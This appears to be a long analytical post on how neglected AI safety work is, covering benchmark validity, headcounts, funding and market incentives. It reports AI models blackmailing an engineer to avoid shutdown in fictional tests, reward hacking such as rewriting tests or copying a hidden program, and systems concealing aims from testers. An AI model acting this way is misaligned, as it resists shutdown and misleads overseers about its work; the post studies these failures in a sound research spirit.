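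Another commenter asked how much less useful a researcher's work is if she doesn't know that AI could cause a catastrophe and so isn't trying to prevent one, and gave guesses from 10% to 98%. In the worked case, the 450 relevant academics would then count as between 9 and 405 people. Leech later judged that the numbers in his post were wrong but the argument was sound, and he asked for any measure of productivity that could replace the headcount.

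Some commenters questioned whether a single weight is enough. One said that a well-developed field helps a lot with neighboring problems, through general tools, models and good practice, but is unlikely to solve a hard problem outside its own focus, so somebody still has to work on that problem directly. If so, part of what academia contributes is a complement, which ln(x + r × y) leaves out. The commenter also expected this help to shrink as the field grows and branches, in which case a weight estimated from the past would be too high for the next thousand academics.

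Others pointed out that safety may require a system both to have the right aims and to be hard to trick. If so, a large total amount of work can obscure the fact that one of these has received none.

The formula also leaves out harm. In the worked case, 270 of the 450 relevant people are capabilities researchers, and the formula counts their contribution to safety without subtracting anything for making AI systems more powerful. A critic of the post argued that nearly all the community's work favours safety over capabilities, while most academic work is neutral or favours capabilities. The true weight for some of the 270 could be negative.

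Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that outside work counts but said the same is true of most causes. Suppose one cause has 100 direct workers and another has 1,000. If outside work triples the effective total for both, the first is still ten times as neglected. If it adds 500 to each, the totals are 600 and 1,500, and the first is only two and a half times as neglected. Outside work therefore matters most for causes that look very small, and Todd thought it probably made AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, though maybe not compared with other very small fields.

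This is a good answer for someone choosing between causes, but someone who has already chosen AI safety needs the absolute number to know whether thousands of people are about to take up her project.

### Which problem, and which solution

The next table shows how large the error can be when someone breaks the 80,000 Hours rule of using the same measure of effort for neglectedness and solvability. In this example, the community is 1,000, outside work is equivalent to another 9,000, and doubling the combined 10,000 would solve about 5% of the problem.

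| Neglectedness: increase from one more worker | Solvability: share solved by 1% more effort | Share solved by one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the community | 0.007%, for the community's effort | 0.0007% |
| 0.01% of everyone | 0.07%, for everyone's effort | 0.0007% |
| 0.1% of the community | 0.07%, for everyone's effort | 0.007% |
| 0.01% of everyone | 0.007%, for the community's effort | 0.00007% |

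The first two rows are each consistent, and they agree. The third measures the new worker against one workforce but credits her with the progress of a workforce ten times as large. The fourth counts the crowd twice. With these errors, two analysts who agree on every fact can reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Vaintrob warned against using a broad definition of a problem to judge its importance and a narrow one to judge its neglectedness, and solvability can bring in a third definition. An analyst might take "AI safety" to mean stopping chatbots from insulting people when she judges solvability, since companies have made quick progress on that. She might then take it to mean preventing a takeover by AI systems when she judges importance, and only research on misalignment when she counts workers. Each judgment may be reasonable, but multiplying them gives a score for a problem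 that doesn't exist, one that is easy, enormous and that almost no one is working on. The opposite choices make AI safety look hopeless and overcrowded.

Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, would count resources by solution rather than by problem. She notes that mass immunisation, the 80,000 Hours example of something that isn't neglected, is a solution, not a problem. If the world spent just as much on health but little of it on vaccines, vaccination would be a neglected solution to the crowded problem of disease. Likewise, she says, the world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, and only a small fraction of that on ways to feed people without sunlight if one happens.

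Her third example, that only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests, was wrong. A commenter replied that such natural solutions are among the best-funded in climate philanthropy. A solution can look neglected to someone just because they haven't met the people working on it.

A rare technique may be neglected for a reason. A commenter who worked in biotechnology described a firm that makes sensors out of aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target. The firm had almost no competition from other aptamer companies but a great deal from companies that sell laboratory tests, because customers want the test result and don't much care how the firm gets it. Likewise, if a rare safety technique is meant to catch AI systems that deceive their users, it competes with every other way of catching them.

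How finely to divide the field depends on the decision. Todd thinks single solutions are often too narrow for planning a career, because the best ones will have changed in ten years, while a cause is broad enough to aim at. For choosing next year's project, it is better to count only the work on each specific solution.

### One word for several jobs

People call a chatbot unsafe if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, writes racist abuse, can be tricked by hidden instructions on a web page into forwarding someone's private email, or copies itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. The first is a matter of reliability, the second of content rules and the third of security, and the fourth is what the safety community fears most. A fix for one may help with another. But a budget, job title or research paper can be labelled "safety" because of any of these problems, so a count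 based on that label includes work on all four.

Leech noted in 2020 that the Stanford Center for AI Safety made no mention of alignment or human-level AI, although it worked on several topics he thought relevant to both. He took this as proof that short-term and long-term safety overlap, but a sceptic could take it as proof that they only share a name. A 2025 list of safety organisations shows 20 workers at the centre, and whether they count as 20 colleagues, 4 or none again depends on SL.

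Safety work can also continue after the word "safety" is dropped from its name. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and anyone counting by name would have recorded a loss.

Even work on the same narrow topic can share only the name. Leech regarded transparency, which means letting people see what a trained system is doing, as the most obvious case of academic work that helps with alignment. A later commenter, who was working on AI for hospital radiology, agreed that research on explaining AI decisions had grown rapidly. But the commenter thought most of it aimed to make users trust a system, often by showing them attractive pictures, and that at least 90% had very little value for understanding how the system works.

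#### What safety benchmarks measure

The best evidence on the "safety" label comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Companies cite benchmark scores as signs of progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far those scores merely reflect a model's general capability.

They collected results for 26 chat models, and separately for 27 base models, which had not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. They combined results from twelve capability benchmarks, covering things like school mathematics and common sense, into a single capabilities score, using the weighting that made the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, scored so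 that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which gives an idea of what counts as high, and the researchers treated anything under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with capabilities, chat models |
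|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists machine-written text that tricks it into harmful answers | −28.4% |
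| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* concludes that around half of safety benchmarks often capture general capabilities, so a company can raise its "safety" scores by building a bigger model. The paper defines safetywashing as presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. Whether a benchmark captures capabilities sometimes depends on the formula used. The paper measured calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, in two common ways. One measure had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy and the other 95.5%.

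A high correlation between capability and a safety benchmark doesn't show whether outside work is a substitute or only shares the label. If TruthfulQA captures honesty, companies that build more capable models are also making them more honest, and the safety community can leave that problem to them. If it captures only accuracy, those companies have done nothing about honesty, and a researcher who moves on has been misled. Ren and colleagues recommend turning to problems that will persist as models grow, but only where the benchmark captures the safety property it is supposed to, which someone has to check by reading the questions. Negative correlations are easier to interpret. More capable models tended to be worse on those properties, so the outside work that made them capable has, if anything, a negative weight.

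The study also gives three reasons that ordinary capabilities work gets labeled as safety research. Companies want to look responsible, academics want grants, and people tend to assume that whatever a safety team or a well-known safety researcher publishes is safety research. The last of these means the label can inflate the count of the community's own work as well as outsiders' work.

The models in the 2024 sample are now out of date, since the strongest included Llama 3 70B, but the confusion over what the benchmarks measure has lasted longer. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They sorted the safety benchmarks into seven groups: refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, detecting unsafe content, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. If the benchmarks in a group measure the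 same thing, they should rank the models in much the same order. But for refusal, detection and bias, the correlations within the group were frequently close to zero or negative.

In four of the groups (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour), benchmarks correlated more strongly with capabilities than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. A benchmark's format was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it agreed with.

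In one question from the bias test BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A BBQ score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement with other benchmarks doesn't make a benchmark bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate properties. They got similar results for models from before and after October 2024.

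*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. That measure had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge exam, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with exam scores.

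The small model Llama 3.1 8B came last of 18 on that second measure and first on AgentHarm, which scores how little of a harmful task an agent completes. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and call all their analyses exploratory. Their results also call for caution because a strong trade-off they found early on between two of the benchmarks, among seven models, disappeared when they had 18.

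### Counting the people and the money

Headcounts mislead in the same ways as benchmark scores. The September 2025 list of safety organisations counts about 620 full-time workers at 68 technical research groups and 489 at 45 organisations for policy, governance or advocacy. The total is about 1,100, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. The list counts people by employer, so it leaves out someone who works on the same problems in an ordinary computer science department. It counts 10 workers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a member of the group thought the number was closer to 18. It counts 25 at a centre in Cambridge, where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of highly advanced AI.

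A 2026 estimate puts the worldwide total for 2025 at 1,250 safety researchers. It starts from the list's total of 1,100 and adds 100 people at Britain's AI Security Institute and 50 in a British state programme that tries to verify AI systems mathematically. The list already included 75 people at the institute, so the estimate may count some of them twice. It also counts nearly 500 policy staff and campaigners as researchers.

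Counting papers makes the field look much larger. About 3.3% of scientific publications on AI in 2023 dealt with safety, broadly defined, and a preliminary and very uncertain figure for 2025 is 7.5%. If researchers were split between topics in the same proportions as papers, those shares of the academics in Leech's estimate would come to thousands of people.

| Who counts as working on AI safety | People |
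|---|---|
| Technical staff at listed safety organisations, 2025 | about 620 |
| The same plus policy, governance and advocacy staff | about 1,100 |
| The same plus the British additions | about 1,250 |
| 3.3% of 90,000 academics | about 3,000 |
| 7.5% of 90,000 academics | about 6,750 |

The last two rows are only illustrative, and they overlap slightly with the others. Even so, widening the definition increases the total elevenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the amount of work done stays the same.

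Estimates of AI safety funding also depend on what they include. In 2022, direct AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, were roughly $65 million to $80 million. Adding other donors and the safety teams inside AI companies brought the total to about $200 million, and adding part of the spending on recruiting and supporting people who might later work on safety brought it to about $300 million. One broad estimate for 2025, which includes grants, company contributions and the British verification programme, puts worldwide safety funding below 1% of the equity that the leading AI companies raise from investors in a year, and at about one five-hundredth of that equity and their data centre costs combined.

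The amount of outside work can also look different when measured in people rather than money. Resolution, a research organisation founded in 2026, wants 40 to 80 staff, which would add between 6% and 13% to the technical headcount. Its $160 million is more than half of the broadest total for 2022, though the money will presumably last several years.

If a community of 1,100 faces 6,750 outsiders who do the same kind of work, returns are logarithmic, and the relevance weight is 0.2, outside work has cut the value of the next hour by 55%. With 3,000 outsiders, the cut is 35%. With 6,750 outsiders and the range of weights that Leech's commenter thought possible, from 0.02 (98% less useful) to 0.9 (10% less useful), the cut runs from 11% to 85%. A better count of outsiders would help, but much less than knowing what the average paper with "safety" in its title is worth.

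## Which problems companies fix without help

Relevance weights describe outside work that people are already doing. A researcher starting a three-year project also has to guess what companies will do before she finishes. If they would fix the problem without her, her project will change very little, however good it is.

A company will probably fix a fault in its AI system without help when four conditions hold:

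1. The fault is visible, so that users, testers or engineers can tell something went wrong.
2. The fault costs the developer or its customers money.
3. Trial and error fixes it. Engineers can attempt a repair, see whether the fault comes back and try again, and no single failure is a disaster.
4. The developer keeps the benefit of the repair, instead of paying for something its rivals get free.

A shop's chatbot that quotes the wrong prices meets all four conditions. Shoppers complain, the shop loses money, engineers can check each new version against the price list, and the developer whose chatbot gets the prices right wins the contract. A safety researcher who worked on this would duplicate work the developer was about to do.

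Other faults meet only some of the conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms fall on people outside the company. For example, people shown in AI-generated sexual imagery without their consent can see the harm, but they aren't the ones paying for the product.

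Companies also fix faults because the law requires it, or because members of the safety community work there.

### Where trial and error breaks down

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the third condition to argue that people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should mostly work on futures where trial and error fails. Engineers in most fields build something, see what goes wrong and correct it until it works. If this process is enough to align advanced AI, he argues, humanity probably survives, because people can fix the problems they see. Most catastrophes therefore happen in futures where the process breaks down.

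Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loop works in 60% of possible futures, where the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and breaks down in the other 40%, where the risk is 50%. The total risk is 20.6%, and 20 percentage points of it come from the futures where the loop breaks down. Cutting the risk in those futures by a tenth lowers the total by 2 percentage points, while the same cut in the others lowers it by 0.06.

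Two ways the loop could break down were already familiar. A fast takeoff might leave no second try, and a system with its own aims might behave well in tests to deceive the testers. Wentworth thinks simpler failures are at least as likely. In his main analogy, a software executive pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have the same problems as before.

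Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, works like the bonus. People judge a system's answers, and the developer trains the system to give answers they judge to be good. This removes some faults, but it also favours any fault that the judges tend to overlook, even in a system too weak to deceive anyone deliberately. Organisations often hide problems, and people usually learn of them after a disaster. Wentworth thinks humanity has survived this because it was hard to cause a disaster that killed everyone with twentieth-century capabilities.

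Some problems go unnoticed because nobody knows what to look for, even though nobody is hiding anything. Someone might ask an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, build it in a garage and share the plans, without ever asking whether the design could easily become a bomb. The generator would pass every test. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. Wentworth also borrows a point from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that people can learn by trial and error to persuade a voter to support a candidate, but not to help the voter work out whether the candidate deserves support, because success at the second task is hard to measure.

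In all these cases the customers are satisfied, at least for a while, so the company has no complaints to act on.

### Is there anything between success and failure?

One critic called the argument structurally invalid because it allows only two cases, one where trial and error works and one where it fails. RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them. If trial and error can work to varying degrees, and humanity survives when it works well enough, then better techniques could improve it enough for humanity to survive. In some of these middle cases, RLHF might work only because researchers had studied it in advance.

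Wentworth replied that companies will use trial and error whether or not alignment researchers help. Customers find faults, companies hire testers, and engineers log bugs, collect the bad cases and train the model to avoid them. Extra research of the same kind matters only if all that activity falls just short, which he considers very unlikely. He also thinks trial and error will almost certainly fail to align the most advanced systems. The critic answered that even if it falls just short in only 5% of possible futures, those might still be the futures where work does the most good.

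This is partly a disagreement about how uncertain we are. Suppose ordinary engineering will supply 1,000 units of trial and error and researchers could add another 100. The extra 100 make the difference only if the amount needed is between 1,000 and 1,100. If it could be anything from 1 to 1,000,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance of that is about 0.7%. If we knew it was between 500 and 5,000, the chance would be about 4%. Suppose the researchers instead looked for a new method with a 5% chance of success in any future where 1,000 units aren't enough. That project would have a 2.5% chance of making the difference under the wide range and 3.5% under the narrow one. Wentworth's advice is therefore clearly right if our uncertainty is wide, as most people's is, and slightly wrong if it is narrow.

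The 5% is also a guess, and another commenter doubted it would be high. Technical fields usually progress through trial and error, so methods that do without it start at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, the failing futures hold 33 times as much risk as the others, so work on them is the better choice unless the same effort would cut the risk in the others by a percentage more than 33 times as large. That could be the case if nobody knew how to begin work on the failing futures.

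The commenter added that researchers can often restate a problem that looks impossible to test in a form they can test. For example, researchers have restated the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and people can now propose toy solutions and look for counterexamples. Wentworth agreed, and said that making hidden problems visible enough to work on is one of the main approaches and the central reason to value interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained system.

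This reply makes outside work look much more useful. If researchers find a way to detect a hidden fault that costs customers money, companies may then fix it themselves. In that case, the engineers' work complements the researchers' work, just as the power to stop a release complements a test.

Companies use trial and error to fix faults that appear in products people use. Researchers can also use it to study faults they deliberately build into a system, or small models that misbehave in a known way. Commercial pressure encourages plenty of work on product faults but much less of this research, because no customer is waiting for the results. Even if products will give no warning of a catastrophe, researchers can still expect to learn a lot from experiments.

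### Do companies fix faults or hide them?

The 2022 argument about slow takeoff assumed that industry would do much of the work on alignment. Wentworth objected that companies will train their systems until customers stop seeing problems, and that the problems may remain. A system with well-hidden faults looks just like one without faults and sells just as well. The danger might then be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

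A defender of the argument replied that people notice even slight misalignment in systems they use often. On this view, most machine-learning researchers agree that Facebook's news feed pursued clicks in a way users somewhat disliked, and they know this largely from using it. Small accidents would teach people more, and many had already become more worried about AI takeover just by seeing systems grow more capable.

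Wentworth thought the Facebook example supported his side. Users disliked the pursuit of clicks, so Facebook changed what it measured. A feed that shows people only what they agree with is harder to correct because each user likes their own feed, though they can still see that other people's feeds are one-sided. The worst faults would be those that nobody connects with the feed. He suspected that fixing visible faults can create hidden ones. If Facebook fights misinformation by promoting an official account that is wrong, more people share the same error and fewer notice it.

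Wentworth had no example of a fault that stayed completely hidden, and he said there couldn't be a widely recognised one, because most people would have missed it. This makes his claim hard to check against the history of social media. Researchers can check it more easily in AI systems by planting a fault and seeing whether training removes or conceals it. The defender's examples are all faults that annoyed or alarmed someone. They are good evidence that companies will hear about irritating behaviour, but weak evidence about a system that behaves well until it has the power to misbehave.

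Even a genuine fix may be of little use for other systems. Another commenter imagined engineers who train a self-driving car in simulation, find that it exploits their scoring rule, and adjust the rule. After 1,001 such patches, including a slight preference for looking at street signs, the car behaves reasonably most of the time. Neither the patches nor the habit of patching until the car works helps anyone align a different kind of system. The company's work on misalignment has made its car safer, but has a relevance weight close to zero.

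Companies might also start too late. Even a slow takeoff of ten years is too short if the necessary research takes eleven, and hiring more people doesn't always speed up research whose steps have to happen in sequence. Early work by the community on such problems keeps much of its value even if industry later puts in far more hours.

### Who pays for a safer chatbot

The second and fourth conditions are about money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses them with a mathematical model of one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build it into their products. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

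The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much further training to do on its own data, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's data carries over to the agency's business. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows, b is the part of the cost that more data can reduce, and a is the part that remains.

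Agencies pay for safety because accidents cost them money. The provider pays for it because it can charge agencies more for a safer model. Moving some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider wouldn't change how much anyone invests, since the provider would recover the cost through its fees.

Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It gains from those customers, but its rivals' losses offset most of that gain for the industry as a whole. With ten agencies, a service similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β equal to 1, the formulas imply that each agency aims for about 2.6 times as much safety data as would maximise their combined profits.

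With m agencies and similarity γ, they also exceed the best level for market welfare (profits plus what consumers gain from the products) only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2.

| How alike the services are (γ) | Fewest agencies for investment to exceed the welfare-maximising level |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 3 |

With two agencies, neither ever reaches the welfare-maximising level. In the example with ten, each ends up about 17% above it. With five agencies and a similarity of 0.5, each falls about 3% short.

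More competitors do not necessarily make a market safer. Going from two agencies to ten, with similarity held at 0.8, cuts each one's target for safety data by about 38%, because each sells less and so gains less from lower costs. Ten competing agencies still invest more than the same ten would if they acted together.

The provider may invest too little, because its training benefits every agency and its fees recover only part of that benefit. It invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry if it gets half the gain through subscription fees, ρ is 0.5, and the agencies still do some training of their own. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately.

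The model is also discouraging for anyone who wants to help with such faults. Suppose an agency aims for 100 units of effective safety data. It adds 70 if the provider supplies 30, and 50 if the provider supplies 50. A charity that gave away 20 units would presumably save the agencies money without making the chatbots safer. Under logarithmic returns, duplicated work keeps some of its value, but in this model it has none until the free data exceeds the agencies' target.

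These results depend on strong assumptions, and Tsoy lists most of them. He assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business, and that more safety data never makes the chatbot less useful. His measure of market welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. When he adds it in an appendix, the best level of investment can go up or down, because a safer chatbot sells more and so also causes more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

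Most importantly, the model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers only errors that firms pay for and that more training data steadily reduces, so the first three conditions hold by assumption. The model gives good reason to expect companies to deal with wrong prices and bad advice, but no evidence that they will deal with hidden aims or prevent an accident that happens only once.

### Shared disasters and research that rivals can copy

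Competition looks worse when an accident harms everyone, including the companies that didn't cause it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites several models of companies racing to build the most advanced AI. In one, the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In another, splitting the industry into more companies moves resources towards speed. In a third, two firms share a risk of disaster and race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high. A company that skimps on safety in one of these races may overtake its rivals, rather than lose customers to them as a travel agency would.

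*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a similar distinction between product accidents, which harm customers, and accidents that harm other people. Trout expects the market to deal with many product accidents. AI systems that invent facts put off customers in high-stakes businesses such as finance, so a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage. Preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably bring such an advantage, and a young company that has to show its investors rapid growth would struggle to wait for any advantage that did come.

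Trout also argues that companies do too little exploratory safety research, even though it might benefit all of them. Such research has large upfront costs, and rivals can copy the findings. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would save each of ten companies $3 million. It is worth $30 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. By contrast, companies can put each improvement to RLHF straight into their own products, and they have refined RLHF extensively. They have less reason to look for entirely new ways of building AI systems with provable safety guarantees.

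Tsoy's provider has a milder version of this problem because it can charge the agencies for some of what they gain. A company that publishes exploratory research gives it to rivals for free. A charity that funds the same research has no reason to mind, because the research does more good when more companies copy it.

Trout infers the shortage of exploratory research from economic theory and doesn't measure it. He offers some evidence that catastrophic risks are neglected: news reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey of machine-learning experts. About 70% of the experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The share that answered "much more" was smaller when the examples of such research included biased AI decisions. The survey covers what researchers consider neglected,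 but not how much companies spend.

Trout recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents. He works for an AI insurer, though he says the company didn't fund the paper. He acknowledges that his proposal would close only part of the gap, because insurers wouldn't pay for speculative new techniques unrelated to their clients' existing products.

### Four problems

The four conditions can be applied to particular faults, though each entry below is a judgment.

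| Problem | Visible? | Costs the developer or its customers? | Does trial and error fix it? | Does the developer keep the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Cheating on tests | Sometimes | Yes | Only the cheating that someone catches | Mostly |
| Concealed aims | No | Not until the system acts on them | No | Very little |
| Requests for help with a novel pathogen | The request, sometimes | The harm falls mainly on others | Only for recognisable requests | Very little |

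**Invented facts.** A chatbot that makes up a refund policy embarrasses the company that uses it, and the company can check the answer against the real policy. Developers have strong reasons to reduce such errors, so another safety researcher would mostly do work that developers would do anyway. The exception is a false claim that nobody is likely to check, such as a plausible one in a field where the user is a beginner. Human judges would tend to miss it for the same reason the user does.

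**Cheating on tests.** Suppose a customer asks an AI system to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and the system rewrites the tests instead. The customer will complain when the program breaks, and the developer will want to stop the cheating. But if the developer penalises only the cheating it detects, the system has an incentive to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Companies will probably fix the crude cheating themselves. Safety researchers can add more by finding ways to detect subtle cheating and by checking whether a fix has made the system honest or only harder to catch.

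**Concealed aims.** A system that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its own aims meets none of the conditions. Customers like it and engineers see no errors to correct. A reliable way of detecting such aims would be expensive to develop, and rivals could copy it once someone published it. Industry is therefore unlikely to replace the community's work on this problem. If researchers did find a reliable test, companies could use it on their own systems, and their engineers' work would then complement the researchers' work.

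A company can see users' requests for help with a novel pathogen and train its system to refuse the obvious ones, with hired testers looking for wordings that get through. A scandal would be costly, which gives it some reason to do this, but that incentive is limited because most of the people an engineered disease would kill are not its customers, the damages could exceed everything it owns, and a stricter filter annoys biologists who pay for the service. It is also hard to know what to refuse. A user can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and nobody can safely make the pathogen to test whether an answer would have worked. Companies will probably filter recognisable requests without help, so the AI safety community's work is worth more on deciding which information is dangerous and on recognising a project from its separate pieces.

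## Industry reliability work

Reliability work is the engineering that makes AI products consistently do what users and customers ask. It deals with faults that people notice and suffer from, so it is the outside work most likely to replace the safety community's. Engineers train a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers, try to stop it inventing facts, and check that it follows an instruction however the user words it. They also try to stop agents from cheating on tasks or doing things nobody authorised.

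Some of the people who do industry reliability work belong to the safety community. Only the work that companies would have done without them counts as outside work, and it is often hard to tell how much that is.

### Training on human feedback

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests in which AI models from across the industry faced invented dilemmas. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior in Anthropic's own models.

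They considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all the human-feedback training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots. When a model worked as an agent and met a dilemma, it probably fell back on the text it had first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

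The researchers then gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, several kinds of extra training. They measured how often it chose the harmful option in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 records of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar records in which the assistant also explains its reasons | about 3% |
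| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the assistant gives good advice | about 1% |

The advice conversations achieved this with about 1/28 as much text as the row above them. The researchers also tried choosing the training records with the preference model, the part of human-feedback training that predicts which answers people will like. This worked worse than asking an ordinary AI model to pick the records where the assistant had resisted. People's preferences in conversation were a poor guide to how an agent should act.

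Training on scenarios that closely resemble the test can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Blackmail happened only in fictional tests, so customers hadn't complained about it, and a team that works through complaints would have had no reason to look for it. Alignment researchers found the fault and then found training that reduced it. The experiments have limits, since most used one of two older models and all the scenarios were invented.

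### Invented facts

Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The concern covered invented facts, other errors and the work of checking for them.

It isn't clear how much progress developers have made on this. Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents to rate their own confidence after each task, which tests whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent gets seven tasks out of ten right and reports 70% confidence on every one. Its confidence matches its success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which three results to check. An agent that reported higher confidence on the seven than on the three would be more useful.

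Recent models have become noticeably better calibrated, but on one of the two sets of tasks they have become no better at telling their good results from their bad, and some of the newest are worse. This suggests that developers have taught models roughly how often they are wrong, but not how to recognize which of their results are wrong. The evidence about invented facts is indirect, since an agent can fail a task without making anything up.

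Rewarding honesty can also go wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was earning a reward meant for honest answers by adding excessive disclaimers. Partly for this reason, the company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Any user would have noticed the disclaimers, and the engineers caught them before the model had any users. Outside work on faults like this one is a substitute for the developer's own work.

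### The same instruction, the same result

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks that involved browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

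They scored reliability separately from success. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, as does one that fails four times out of five. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because the customer knows what to expect from either.

Over 24 months the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on general ones. Agents coped well with broken tools but often had trouble when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often as consistent as large ones, or more consistent. Rule violations, such as changing an account without authorisation, did fall markedly, and the most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong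 amount. These results come from only two sets of tasks, and an AI model judged the violations.

The slow progress is surprising because inconsistency seems to meet all four conditions under which companies fix a fault without help. Progress may be slow partly because buyers can't easily see inconsistency before they buy, since most benchmarks report one accuracy figure from one run. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers deliberately worked on them. If so, a good public measure of consistency might lead companies to improve consistency too.

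Such an improvement would do little about misalignment. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They use "safety" to mean limiting the damage when an agent fails at a legitimate task, which leaves out misalignment, the problem that most worries the safety community.

More consistent models would help the community's testers, though. If a model misbehaves on a task in one run out of a hundred, five test runs will miss the misbehavior 95% of the time. If the model did the same thing on every run, one test run would be enough.

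### Cheating during training

Companies train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. In one case from OpenAI's technical report on a security incident in July 2026, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and scored well, so training reinforced this behavior.

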